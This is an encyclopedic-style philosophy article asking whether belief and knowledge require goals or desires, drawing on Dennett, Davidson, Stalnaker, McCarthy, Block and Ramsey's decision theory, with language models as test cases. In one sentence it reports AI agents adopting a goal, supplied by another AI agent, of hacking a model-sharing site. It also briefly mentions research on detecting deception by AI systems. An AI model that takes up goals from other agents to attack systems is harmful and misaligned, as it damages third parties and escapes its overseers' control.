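# Does belief require goals? Whether a system must aim at something for its states to count as belief or knowledge

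## What the question asks

To believe something is to take it to be true. Someone who believes that a shop is shut will usually act on that belief, by staying at home or going elsewhere. Some philosophers of mind hold that a state is a belief only because it works together with something the believer wants to guide action, so a being with no goals would have no beliefs. Others hold that a system could represent the world, and even know things about it, while wanting nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) traces the idea that belief and action belong together to the pragmatist tradition, and to Alexander Bain and Charles Peirce in the second half of the nineteenth century. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given the dispute new cases, since they produce many statements about the world and it is unclear whether they want anything.

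A weather program receives readings of pressure and humidity and prints "rain, 0.8", meaning an 80% chance of rain in the next few hours. Nothing else happens, and perhaps nobody reads the printout. A householder then connects the same program, unaltered, to a motor that closes the storm shutters whenever the figure passes 0.7. Next door, a woman looks at the sky and takes an umbrella to work. Which of these believes that it will rain, the program alone, the program connected to the motor, or the woman?

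Almost everyone will say that the woman believes it will rain. People might say the shutter system "thinks it's going to rain" without meaning much by it. The program on its own is harder to classify, because it does exactly the same computation as the shutter system. If adding a motor and a threshold gives the program a belief it didn't have before, then belief requires more than the prediction. If adding them makes no difference, then either the program already believes it will rain or neither system does. If neither does, the woman has something more than a prediction that leads to action.

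### Content, belief, desire, knowledge

The *content* of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo's belief that the earth moves. Its content is the proposition that the earth moves, and an English speaker who agrees with Galileo has a belief with the same content, though the two would express it in different sentences. Different attitudes can also share a content, as when the woman expects rain and a farmer hopes for it. So there are two questions about the weather program's 0.8. What makes it about rain, rather than about barometer readings or nothing at all? And what, if anything, makes it a belief?

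The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a thin definition of *belief*, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, whether or not we are thinking about it at the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts from the same idea and adds that what people commonly take to unify beliefs is their role in producing intentional action: a believer is typically disposed to act as if the claim were true. The weather program has some claim to meet the thin definition. Left unconnected, it has no claim to meet the addition. (Its 0.8 is a degree of confidence, where the woman may simply expect rain, but one can ask of a half-hearted expectation too whether it needs a desire beside it.)

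A *desire* sets a goal, and need not involve longing. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes an account that characterises desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories are action-based, and in their more careful version a desire is a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring about the desired thing. On that version desire depends on belief, and the open question is whether belief also depends on desire.

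Other theories allow a creature to have desires even if it cannot act. Galen Strawson imagines creatures that feel pleasure and displeasure but were never able to act, and he takes them to have desires. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with the use of a representation to drive reward-based learning, which would allow desires in a creature that can neither move nor feel. On these theories the creatures have desires, so they are not examples of belief without desire. But if either theory is right, the weather program could lack a motor and still have desires.

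Belief and desire also differ in what is at fault when they fail to match the world. If the woman believes that it will rain and the day stays dry, she has made a mistake, but her desire to stay dry is not mistaken if she gets soaked. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. Beliefs should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. In Elizabeth Anscombe's usual illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the error is in his shopping. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the error is in the detective's list.

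The two lists could be identical word for word, so direction of fit depends on a state's role rather than its form. The same holds in mathematical models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two ways to model an agent. The more familiar one, from economics, has a probabilistic model of the world and a separate utility function, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The other treats the agent as an active predictor whose goal is itself a probability distribution. A high probability for "the carpets stay dry" could then be a forecast or a target, and we could tell which only by seeing what the system does with it.

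Not everyone accepts such a clean division. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that desires have correctness conditions just as beliefs do, because they represent, rightly or wrongly, how good or bad an option is for the creature. On this view, the states that the world has to match are intentions and the motor urges that accompany desire. Ruth Millikan has drawn attention to states that both describe the world and direct action, such as the bee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and guides the other bees' flight. The signal to the shutter motor seems to be one of these states. It can fail by going off when no rain is coming or by not getting the shutters to close.

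*Knowledge* requires at least truth, since nobody knows that it will rain if it will not. Philosophers have often treated knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, but Timothy Williamson rejected that approach. *Belief and Knowledge* discusses his view that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, not a variety of belief, and that a person can know something only if it is true. If he is right, showing that the weather program has no beliefs is not enough to show that it knows nothing.

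### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about belief and goals often slide between these:

- (a) We cannot find out what a system believes without assuming something about what it wants.
- (b) Nothing has beliefs unless it also has desires.
- (c) A state's content depends on goals or functions.
- (d) Knowledge requires an aim at truth.

Claim (a) is about evidence, and the umbrella example shows why it is appealing. A person who believes that it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. So a man who goes out without an umbrella may expect sunshine, or he may like the rain. Decision theorists who infer a person's degree of belief from the bets she would accept need similar assumptions about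 what she values. Researchers who try to detect deception by AI systems need them too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. For language models, the goals are often as uncertain as the beliefs, which leaves any attribution "very underdetermined".

Although anybody can read the weather program's figure, (a) still holds for it, because reading the output assumes what the output is for. The printed 0.8 is evidence of an internal estimate of 0.8 only if the maker set the program up to print its estimate. If an umbrella seller had added 0.3 to every figure, the estimate would be 0.5.

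None of this settles (b), which is about what belief is. The man without the umbrella may have a definite belief about the weather that his behaviour fails to reveal. A philosopher who thinks the man would keep that belief even if he lost all his desires accepts (a) and rejects (b). Someone could also coherently accept (b) and reject (a), by holding that belief requires desire but that a good enough brain scan would show the woman's expectation of rain without any assumption about how she feels about getting wet.

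The usual description of what beliefs do supports (b). Functionalists define mental states by their typical causes and effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four connections that they often treat as characteristic of belief: it arises from inference, arises from perception, leads to assertion, and together with a desire leads to an intention to act. The weather program has rough counterparts of perception and assertion, since it takes in readings and produces a forecast. It has no obvious counterpart of the link with desire. Anyone who thinks that link is indispensable has to deny that the program believes anything, while defenders of belief without goals can treat it as a common effect that a particular believer may lack. Interpretationists consider the link indispensable in a strong sense, because they think that having beliefs and desires is the same thing as being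 a system whose behaviour is well explained by ascribing them.

Under (b), the verdict on the shutter system depends on whether its threshold counts as a desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states, and finds good reasons on that definition to view many AI systems as having beliefs and desires. The shutter system probably doesn't meet the definition, because it starts a motor when a number passes 0.7 and nothing in it represents closed shutters or dry carpets as the state to reach. A system that phoned the householder when the motor jammed would be a better candidate.

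Claim (c) involves functions, which are not desires. The heart has the function of pumping blood but has no desires. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. On this view, the program's figure might be about rain because someone built the program to track rain, even though the program has no desires. Anyone who says this and also counts the figure as a belief accepts (c) and rejects (b). Success semantics ties content to desire. It identifies a belief's content with the condition under which the actions it causes satisfy the desires behind them, so the unconnected program has no content of this kind. A philosopher could also accept (b) without (c), by saying that the figure is about rain simply because it rises and falls with the chance of rain, but that no such state is a belief until a system uses it in trying to satisfy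 a desire.

Claim (d) may involve no desire for anything beyond the truth, and on some readings no desire at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two versions of the slogan that belief aims at truth. In one, a believer *intends* to form true beliefs; in the other, a believer *ought* to have true beliefs and no false ones. The first gives the believer a goal, but the second sets a standard of correctness, which need not be anyone's goal. Someone who accepts (d) might grant that the weather program believes it will rain but deny that it knows this, because nothing in it aims at getting the answer right. Someone who rejects (d) could credit the program with knowledge once its forecasts are reliable enough.

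### Five things called a goal

"Goal" is at least as ambiguous as "belief". An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action, and the woman has one once she has settled on taking the umbrella. A *desire* is weaker, since she may also want to travel light and still carry the umbrella. A *selected function* is the effect for which evolution or learning kept a part or state. A *designer's purpose* belongs to the person who built or set up the system, such as the householder who wants dry carpets. A *training objective* is a quantity that a training procedure pushes up or down.

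These differ even in the weather program. Suppose its maker trained it on old records to reduce the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.8 then has an error of 0.04 if it rains (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it stays dry. This error doesn't take the householder's carpets into account, and the program can keep forecasting after training without anyone computing it. The program still has the internal states that survived training because they helped to lower the error. One of them may have the selected function of tracking a fall in pressure, which is neither what the householder wanted nor what the training procedure measured.

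What a theory implies about machines depends heavily on which of the five it refers to. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, allow that a learning process can establish functions as evolution does, and that designers' intentions might assign them in some artificial systems. They also report a proposal by Patrick Butlin that sets stricter conditions for desires. On this proposal, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help to achieve a goal over several steps, but it has desires only if it also uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired a coherent set of them through learning. The shutter system does not meet the condition for agency, because it learns nothing from what happens after the shutters close.

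Computer scientists' use of the word "belief" does not settle whether belief requires goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts an engineering view, which treats an agent as a tool that performs tasks for people, with a tradition that models human thinking by giving agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When a programmer labels a component "beliefs", the label reflects the programmer's purpose.

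### Language models and language agents

A language model is a neural network, a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. In pretraining, engineers run it over a huge body of text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should favour "be". The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions, so engineers fine-tune it by training it further on examples of prompts and good responses. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs more probable if they receive a high score, for instance because human judges ranked similar ones as helpful and honest. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To make a *language agent*, engineers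 place the model in a program that gives it memory, tools and tasks, so that its text can run code or send a message.

People often infer from the first stage of training that a language model only predicts words. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who make this inference overlook the later training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. By the same reasoning, the weather program only reduces squared gaps. Rejecting the inference removes one quick argument against the model having beliefs or desires, but it doesn't show that the model has them.

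A chatbot that answers "probably" when a user asks about rain is much like the unconnected weather program. An agent built from the same model and given control of the shutters is closer to the shutter system, except that its instructions can state a goal in words. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one such agent, built by Park and colleagues, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The goal doesn't have to come from a person. *Math for AI safety* recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent had supplied this goal, so it is hard to call it a designer's purpose, and it was not a training objective.

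Giving a model tools also changes the evidence about what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a purely conversational model has no strong distinction between acting and communicating. It is easy to catch such a model asserting one thing and then the opposite, and since it does nothing else, it is not obvious what would show which assertion, if either, represents its real belief. The paper suggests that software agents may be easier to study because they have more opportunities to act against what they assert. For example, an agent might write "it will stay dry" and then close the shutters. An observer would still need some idea of what the agent was trying to achieve to infer its belief from this.

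## Belief and desire ascribed together to explain behaviour

Interpretationists treat belief and desire as two parts of a single explanation of behaviour. They base their theory of belief on an observer's need to assume something about what an agent wants.

### What an interpreter does

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with three ways people predict what a thing will do. They can take the *physical stance* and apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. They can take the *design stance* and assume it will work as designed, which is how most of us know when an alarm clock will ring. Where neither is practical, they take the *intentional stance*. They treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs.

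An interpreter needs to consider desires when ascribing beliefs, well before predicting behaviour. Nobody believes every truth within view. Dennett does not normally know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in the room he is in, although he could easily find out. He therefore credits a system with the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests. An interpreter who did not know what the woman with the umbrella cared about would struggle to say which facts about her street she had taken in. For desires, the interpreter begins with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and the like, and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation, for instance that a clever and apparently honest friend said something untrue.

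Dennett turns this method into a theory of belief. He claims that a system believes something if the method reliably predicts its behaviour and the best interpretation includes that belief, and that there is nothing more to believing.

Donald Davidson came to a similar view through language. Suppose a stranger looks at the sky and says something in a language we have never heard. If we knew he expected rain, we could guess what his words meant, and if we knew what they meant, we could tell what he expected. We know neither, so we have to work out both together. Davidson's interpreter does this by assuming that the stranger is coherent and mostly right about what is in front of him. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson concluded from these constraints on the interpreter that any correct ascription of belief must respect norms of coherence and rationality.

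Desire matters here because people speak for reasons, as they do other things. Davidson's "primary reason" for an action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, pairs a belief with a desire or some other favourable attitude. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. His requirements were much stricter than Dennett's, though. Couto reports that Davidson held that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another, which would exclude the clam that Dennett describes as believing that there is danger about.

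Lewis (1974) gives a third version in *Radical interpretation*, which began as a response to Davidson, according to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to derive Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. The interpreter should credit Karl with the attitudes that someone with his history ought to have, and those attitudes should make sense of what he does. Even with all the physical facts, the interpreter still works out belief and desire together.

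### Stalnaker's two definitions

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, he defines desiring that P as a disposition to do what would "tend to bring it about that P" if one's beliefs were true. Believing that P is a disposition to do what would "tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are", if P and one's other beliefs were true.

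Each definition mentions the other state because neither belief nor desire alone would lead the woman to the umbrella stand. The definitions would be circular if Stalnaker meant us to work out her beliefs first and then her desires, but we can work out both together by looking for beliefs and desires that jointly fit everything she is disposed to do.

The definitions also seem to leave open what a being with no desires believes. Suppose the woman loses all her desires and sits in a chair. Because she has no desires, sitting there satisfies them equally well whether it rains or stays dry. Her dispositions therefore fit the belief that it will rain exactly as well as the belief that it won't, and nothing else in the definition separates the two.

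### One umbrella, many explanations

Suppose all we have seen is a woman carrying an umbrella to work. She may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect a fine day and want to return the umbrella to a colleague. She may have no view about the weather and think an umbrella makes her look respectable. She could also expect rain and want to get soaked, if she believes the umbrella is full of holes and doesn't want anyone to ask why she left it at home. For any belief about the weather, we can find a desire, and if necessary a further belief, that would make carrying the umbrella sensible.

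Behaviour alone also doesn't show how strong a belief or desire is. A woman who thinks rain is likely and mildly dislikes getting wet will carry an umbrella, and so will a woman who thinks rain is unlikely but badly wants to keep her suede coat dry. This is why Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, says that we can ascribe beliefs and desires only together, usually against a rich background of other attitudes.

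Requiring the woman to be rational does not rule out any of these explanations, since each gives her a good reason for what she does. The requirement starts to help when we see more of her behaviour. If she leaves the umbrella on the colleague's desk and walks home without it, we have a reason to prefer the explanation that she was returning it. If she takes the washing in before she leaves, and later stands under an awning when the first drops fall, the wish to look respectable explains neither action.

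Charity helps us interpret even a single action, because it requires us to consider her evidence. If she has just looked up at a black sky, she ought not to expect fierce sun, and an interpreter who says she does needs to explain why. Charity also counts against ascribing to her a wish to arrive at work soaked, since few people want that.

A preference for simplicity counts against explanations that fit the behaviour only by becoming elaborate. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, prefers whichever ascription uses fewer beliefs and changes them less, provided that it accounts for the same behaviour and the same changes of internal state. If a woman carries an umbrella on five wet mornings, one could explain each morning by a different errand, but a standing wish to stay dry explains all five more simply.

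McCarthy, a computer scientist, expected such criteria to leave one serious candidate in nearly every case of practical interest. He compared the interpreter to someone solving a cryptogram, who never proves that the solution is unique but almost never finds a second one unless the message is very short. Seeing one woman with one umbrella is like having a very short message, because several ascriptions could fit. For cases where more than one ascription is reasonably good, he suggested that a system believes something if all of them include that belief. If only some include the belief that it will rain, the woman does not count as believing it, though she may still count as believing that she is holding an umbrella.

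Dennett thinks that nobody is perfectly rational, so no interpretation of a person fits perfectly, and in principle two could be about equally good and better than any other. There would then be no fact about which set of beliefs the person really had, although it would be an objective fact that the two interpretations tied. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose account begins with W. V. Quine, gives a stronger form of the thesis, that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

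The cryptogram comparison seems right for beliefs about nearby objects, where a wrong guess soon fails to make sense of what the person does next. It is less convincing for the trade-off between strength of belief and strength of desire, since decision theorists have shown that even a full record of choices can fit more than one pairing of the two unless we add assumptions about value. Charity about desires works only if the interpreter knows roughly what that kind of creature needs, which is much harder to say for a language model than for a dog.

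### Thermostats, lecterns and Martians

If beliefs are whatever the best interpretation ascribes, a very simple device might have some. McCarthy argued that a thermostat does, and admitted that he did so partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent, arise from observation, and lead to action that suits the goal.

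Ascribing beliefs and desires to a single thermostat adds little to what an engineer already knows. McCarthy's point was partly about thermostats as a class, since much the same description in terms of beliefs fits them all, even though they measure and represent temperature by many different mechanisms. His larger case was about computer programs. We may have a program's complete listing but be unable to observe its current state, and simulating it could take a billion times too long. Saying what the program believes and wants may then be the best way to express what we do know. He gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. The possible explanations included the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believing that it was cold there and the furnace thermostat mistakenly believing that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong. The downstairs controller had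 tried to shut off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

An obvious objection is that this makes belief too easy to ascribe. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. If it were rational, it would stay where it is, which is what it does. Dennett answers that ascribing these attitudes gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the attitudes to fit. McCarthy's preference for economy likewise keeps us from ascribing beliefs to stones.

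This answer raises a harder problem, because what helps us predict something depends on how clever we are. Dennett borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone, as a good engineer can predict a thermostat. Do we have no beliefs from their point of view? Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. They could calculate the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who didn't see that would not have understood what happened.

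Dennett then imagines the Martian and a human competing to make a prediction. The human hears Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call, in which she learns that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to track the car through every junction and near-collision on the way. Dennett says that we may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

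The reply keeps belief from depending on the observer, but it does not exclude the thermostat. The constancy McCarthy saw across different mechanisms is a pattern of the same sort, though a thin one. Dennett accepts this and says the thermostat's states have hardly any content. It has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water level in a tank, so at most it believes, as Frankish puts it, "that the something is too something". If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other tasks, until its states could hardly be about anything except the heat in that room. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real representation begins.

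*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a test for when belief and desire help explain a system's behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food therefore unites cases that physiology does not. A thermostat seems to fail this test because one mechanism accounts for everything it does, and the shutter system fails for the same reason.

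### A machine that looks up its answers

These tests all concern behaviour and how best to explain it. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that behaviour is not enough. The number of conversations that people could type within an hour is enormous but finite. Imagine that programmers list every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, choosing replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

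Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, and a longer list would cover a longer test. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block argues that the same method could in principle run a robot, because the senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns in a finite time. Yet an interpreter who saw only the replies would credit the machine with Aunt Bertha's beliefs about her nephew, and probably with a wish to humour him.

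One reply to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If the judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the table would need 10<sup>60</sup> branches. Dennett similarly argues that small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so anything as compact and versatile as a brain must rely on general principles of representation. Rich, sensible behaviour is therefore good evidence that a real system is not using a table. But this doesn't answer Block, who needs only the possibility of such a machine to refute a claim about what thought consists in.

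Another reply is that the machine does lack intelligence, but that the fault lies in its conversation, because other people supplied every line, like a suitor reciting verses whispered by a friend. But we can't tell from the lines alone that someone else supplied them. Block describes a similar case, in which a man plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who stops admiring his play on learning how he did it is judging the play partly by where the moves came from.

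An interpretationist could add a condition that excludes lookup tables. *AI Wellbeing* describes "supplemented" versions of the view, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough only if certain background conditions hold. This would exclude Block's machine, but the interpretationist would have to admit that patterns in behaviour don't settle whether a system has beliefs. The added condition need not be chauvinistic. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, because he excludes only one way of producing behaviour.

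Block's machine is a problem for the claim that behaving like a believer is sufficient for belief. It is not an example of belief without desire, because the same lookup table produces Aunt Bertha's opinions and her wishes, and anyone who dismisses either will dismiss both.

### From ascribing desires to requiring them

Interpretationists have a good case that we ascribe beliefs and desires together. To conclude that nothing has beliefs without desires, they need something like this argument:

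1. Every correct interpretation that ascribes beliefs to a system also ascribes desires to it.
2. A system has beliefs only if some correct interpretation ascribes them, and it has the desires that the interpretation ascribes.
3. So every system with beliefs has desires.

The umbrella example does not establish premise 1, because it concerns what we can work out from a little behaviour. The premise has to hold even for an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl.

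Premise 2 turns a fact about ascription into a fact about belief. Dennett grants it, and so does Davidson in his remark about the fully informed interpreter. *AI Wellbeing* follows William Child in distinguishing the claim that being interpretable as a believer *constitutes* having beliefs from the weaker claim that the two always go together. The weaker claim is enough for the argument, but without the stronger one it is hard to see why we should expect the two to go together in a being very unlike us.

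Philosophers who hold what Frankish calls "deep" theories have no reason to grant premise 2. They take beliefs to be internal states that represent the world and that a system can use to reason and decide. Dennett compares belief, on this kind of view, to a virus, whose presence is an objective matter about which observers make educated guesses. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever assumes that the patient's immune system reacts in the usual way, but a patient whose immune system did nothing could still have the virus.

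A deep theorist may still think that belief requires desire, if an internal state counts as a belief because of its part in decisions. Frankish classes Lewis as a deep theorist, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) thought that he had posed the problem about Karl too individualistically and should have considered others of Karl's kind. If a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in people generally, Karl might still expect rain even without any desires of his own, because he would be in the state that leads other people to fetch umbrellas.

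McCarthy doesn't rely on premise 1. He asks that a system's beliefs include some obvious consequences of one another, change in reasonable ways and be as consistent as possible. He then adds that goals can *strengthen* an ascription. He would still like to say that a thermostat knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since saying so might help with the repair. This case is very close to the weather program without its motor. But his defence depends on our calling the thermostat a broken control system, which we do because we know its purpose.

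The answer may also lie between yes and no. *AI Wellbeing* reports Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief involves dispositions to act, to think and to have conscious experiences, and that a being with only some of these is a borderline believer. A creature that drew conclusions and felt surprise but wanted nothing would presumably fall into this category. In a note, Dennett mentions similar creatures, "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" with no use for observing, predicting or communicating, and says he cannot see what would lead us to call them intelligent. His remark concerns our grounds for ascribing thought to them, and it shows that they have no thoughts only if we have already accepted premise 2.

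Stalnaker's definition of belief needs no interpreter. It seemed to deny beliefs to the woman in the chair, but it would allow them if "whatever they are" also covers desires that she might come to have. She would then believe that it will rain if she *would* take the umbrella were she to want to stay dry, even if she wants nothing at present. This reading needs Block's distinction between a disposition to respond and a capacity to respond given certain internal states, a capacity that a paralysed person can keep. Belief would require only that a desire could put it to use. The weather program might even qualify, since its figure began closing shutters as soon as the householder attached a motor, although the householder chose the threshold that stood in for a desire.

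## Degrees of belief measured by choices

A woman's choice to carry an umbrella does not, on its own, show how much is due to belief and how much to desire. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to separate the two in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He assumed that people weigh each outcome by how likely they think it is, then choose the action they expect to get them the most of what they want. On that assumption, a well-designed series of choices shows both how strongly she holds her beliefs and how much she wants each outcome.

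### Ramsey's method

The simplest way to measure how strongly someone believes it will rain would be to ask how much she would pay for a ticket worth £10 if it does. Ramsey thought this inexact, partly because an extra pound matters less to people who already have many, and partly because some people enjoy betting and others avoid it. He needed a scale for how much she wants different outcomes before he could measure her beliefs, and he built it from a single proposition that she thinks is as likely to be true as false.

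Suppose she prefers a concert ticket to a pencil. The interpreter offers her two gambles on a coin. One pays the ticket on heads and the pencil on tails, and the other pays the pencil on heads and the ticket on tails. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Write p for her degree of belief in heads and U for how much she values a prize, which economists call its *utility*. Her indifference means that

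p × U(ticket) + (1 − p) × U(pencil) = p × U(pencil) + (1 − p) × U(ticket)

Since she values the prizes differently, p must be 0.5. The inference fails if she cares how the coin lands apart from the prizes, so Ramsey required a proposition that is *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth or falsity alone doesn't matter to her. He also assumed that her degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out.

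The interpreter can now use the coin to build a scale of how much she wants things, with the pencil at 0 and the ticket at 100. These numbers are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If she is indifferent between a book for certain and a coin toss for the ticket or the pencil, the book lies halfway, at 50. If she is indifferent between a scarf for certain and a toss for the ticket or the book, the scarf is at 75. By repeatedly halving the gaps, the interpreter can place anything she wants on the scale as precisely as her preferences allow.

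The interpreter now offers her the ticket if it rains tomorrow and the pencil if it doesn't, or else the scarf for certain. Suppose she is indifferent. Then the scarf is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, and her degree of belief in rain follows:

p = (U(sure) − U(loss)) / (U(win) − U(loss)) = (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75

If we had doubled every value on the scale and then added 20, the pencil would be at 20, the scarf at 170 and the ticket at 220. The answer would be 150 divided by 200, which is still 0.75.

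Rain, however, is not ethically neutral. If the concert is outdoors, a ticket is worth less when it rains, which is when she wins it. Ramsey therefore used whole possible worlds as prizes, so that the weather is already part of what she wins. He assumed that for any value on the scale there is a rainy world and a dry world with that value. Critics have also objected to his need for ethically neutral propositions. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, finds Ramsey's theorem attractive but somewhat incomplete, and offers a new one that does not require such propositions.

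The method depends on her preferring some prizes to others. If she were indifferent between all of them, U(win) and U(loss) would be equal and the formula would give 0 divided by 0. A monk without preferences would therefore have no degree of belief that Ramsey could measure. He could still have degrees of belief if choices only measure belief, but not if belief consists in choices. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

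### What the later theorems add

Ramsey's successors proved fuller results of the same kind, now called *representation theorems*. These theorems impose conditions on a person's preferences, for instance that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If her preferences meet the conditions, there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

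The statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that needs no coin. He treated an act as a list of what happens in each state of the world, so taking the umbrella might mean staying dry if it rains and carrying it for nothing if it doesn't. To learn whether the woman thinks rain is more likely than a train strike, we ask whether she would rather win a prize if it rains or if there is a strike. If her preferences meet Savage's conditions, such comparisons are consistent enough to give each event a number. But the theorem requires her to have preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states, including an act that leaves her soaked only if the day stays dry.

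Richard Jeffrey dropped the separation between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, a person ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true, whether the proposition is that it will rain or that she will take an umbrella. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. The theorem does not require preferences about impossible-sounding acts, but many of the preferences it does require are about things nobody can choose, such as whether it will rain.

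### Different beliefs behind the same choices

For choices to constitute beliefs, each complete pattern of choices should fit only one set of degrees of belief. Suppose the woman's degree of belief in rain is 0.8 and her utilities are those in the top row of this table. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

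| Belief in rain | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 19.2 | 8 |

To get the middle row, we multiply the probability of rain by a number k, here one quarter, and divide the utilities of everything that happens in the rain by k. The probabilities of rain and a dry day are now both 0.2. They add up to 0.4 instead of 1, so we divide each by 0.4 to get 0.5. For the bottom row, k is one sixteenth. Expected utility multiplies probability by utility, so k cancels out, and dividing the probabilities by their sum multiplies every expected utility by the same amount. The umbrella therefore has 2.4 times the expected utility of no umbrella in every row. The ratio would also stay the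 same for any other pair of acts whose outcomes depend on the weather, so we could not use such choices to tell the three rows apart.

Her choices can still show that she treats rain as possible, because multiplying by k never turns a positive probability into zero. They also show how much the rain matters to her decisions, which is the probability of rain multiplied by what is at stake if it comes, but they don't show how much of that is belief and how much is desire.

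The shutter system, with its threshold of 0.7, has the same problem. An interpreter who thinks soaked carpets and needlessly closed shutters are equally bad would take a printed 0.7 to mean a 0.5 chance of rain, because closing the shutters would then make sense only when rain is more likely than not. An interpreter who thinks needless closing is 7/3 times as bad as soaked carpets would take it to mean a 0.7 chance.

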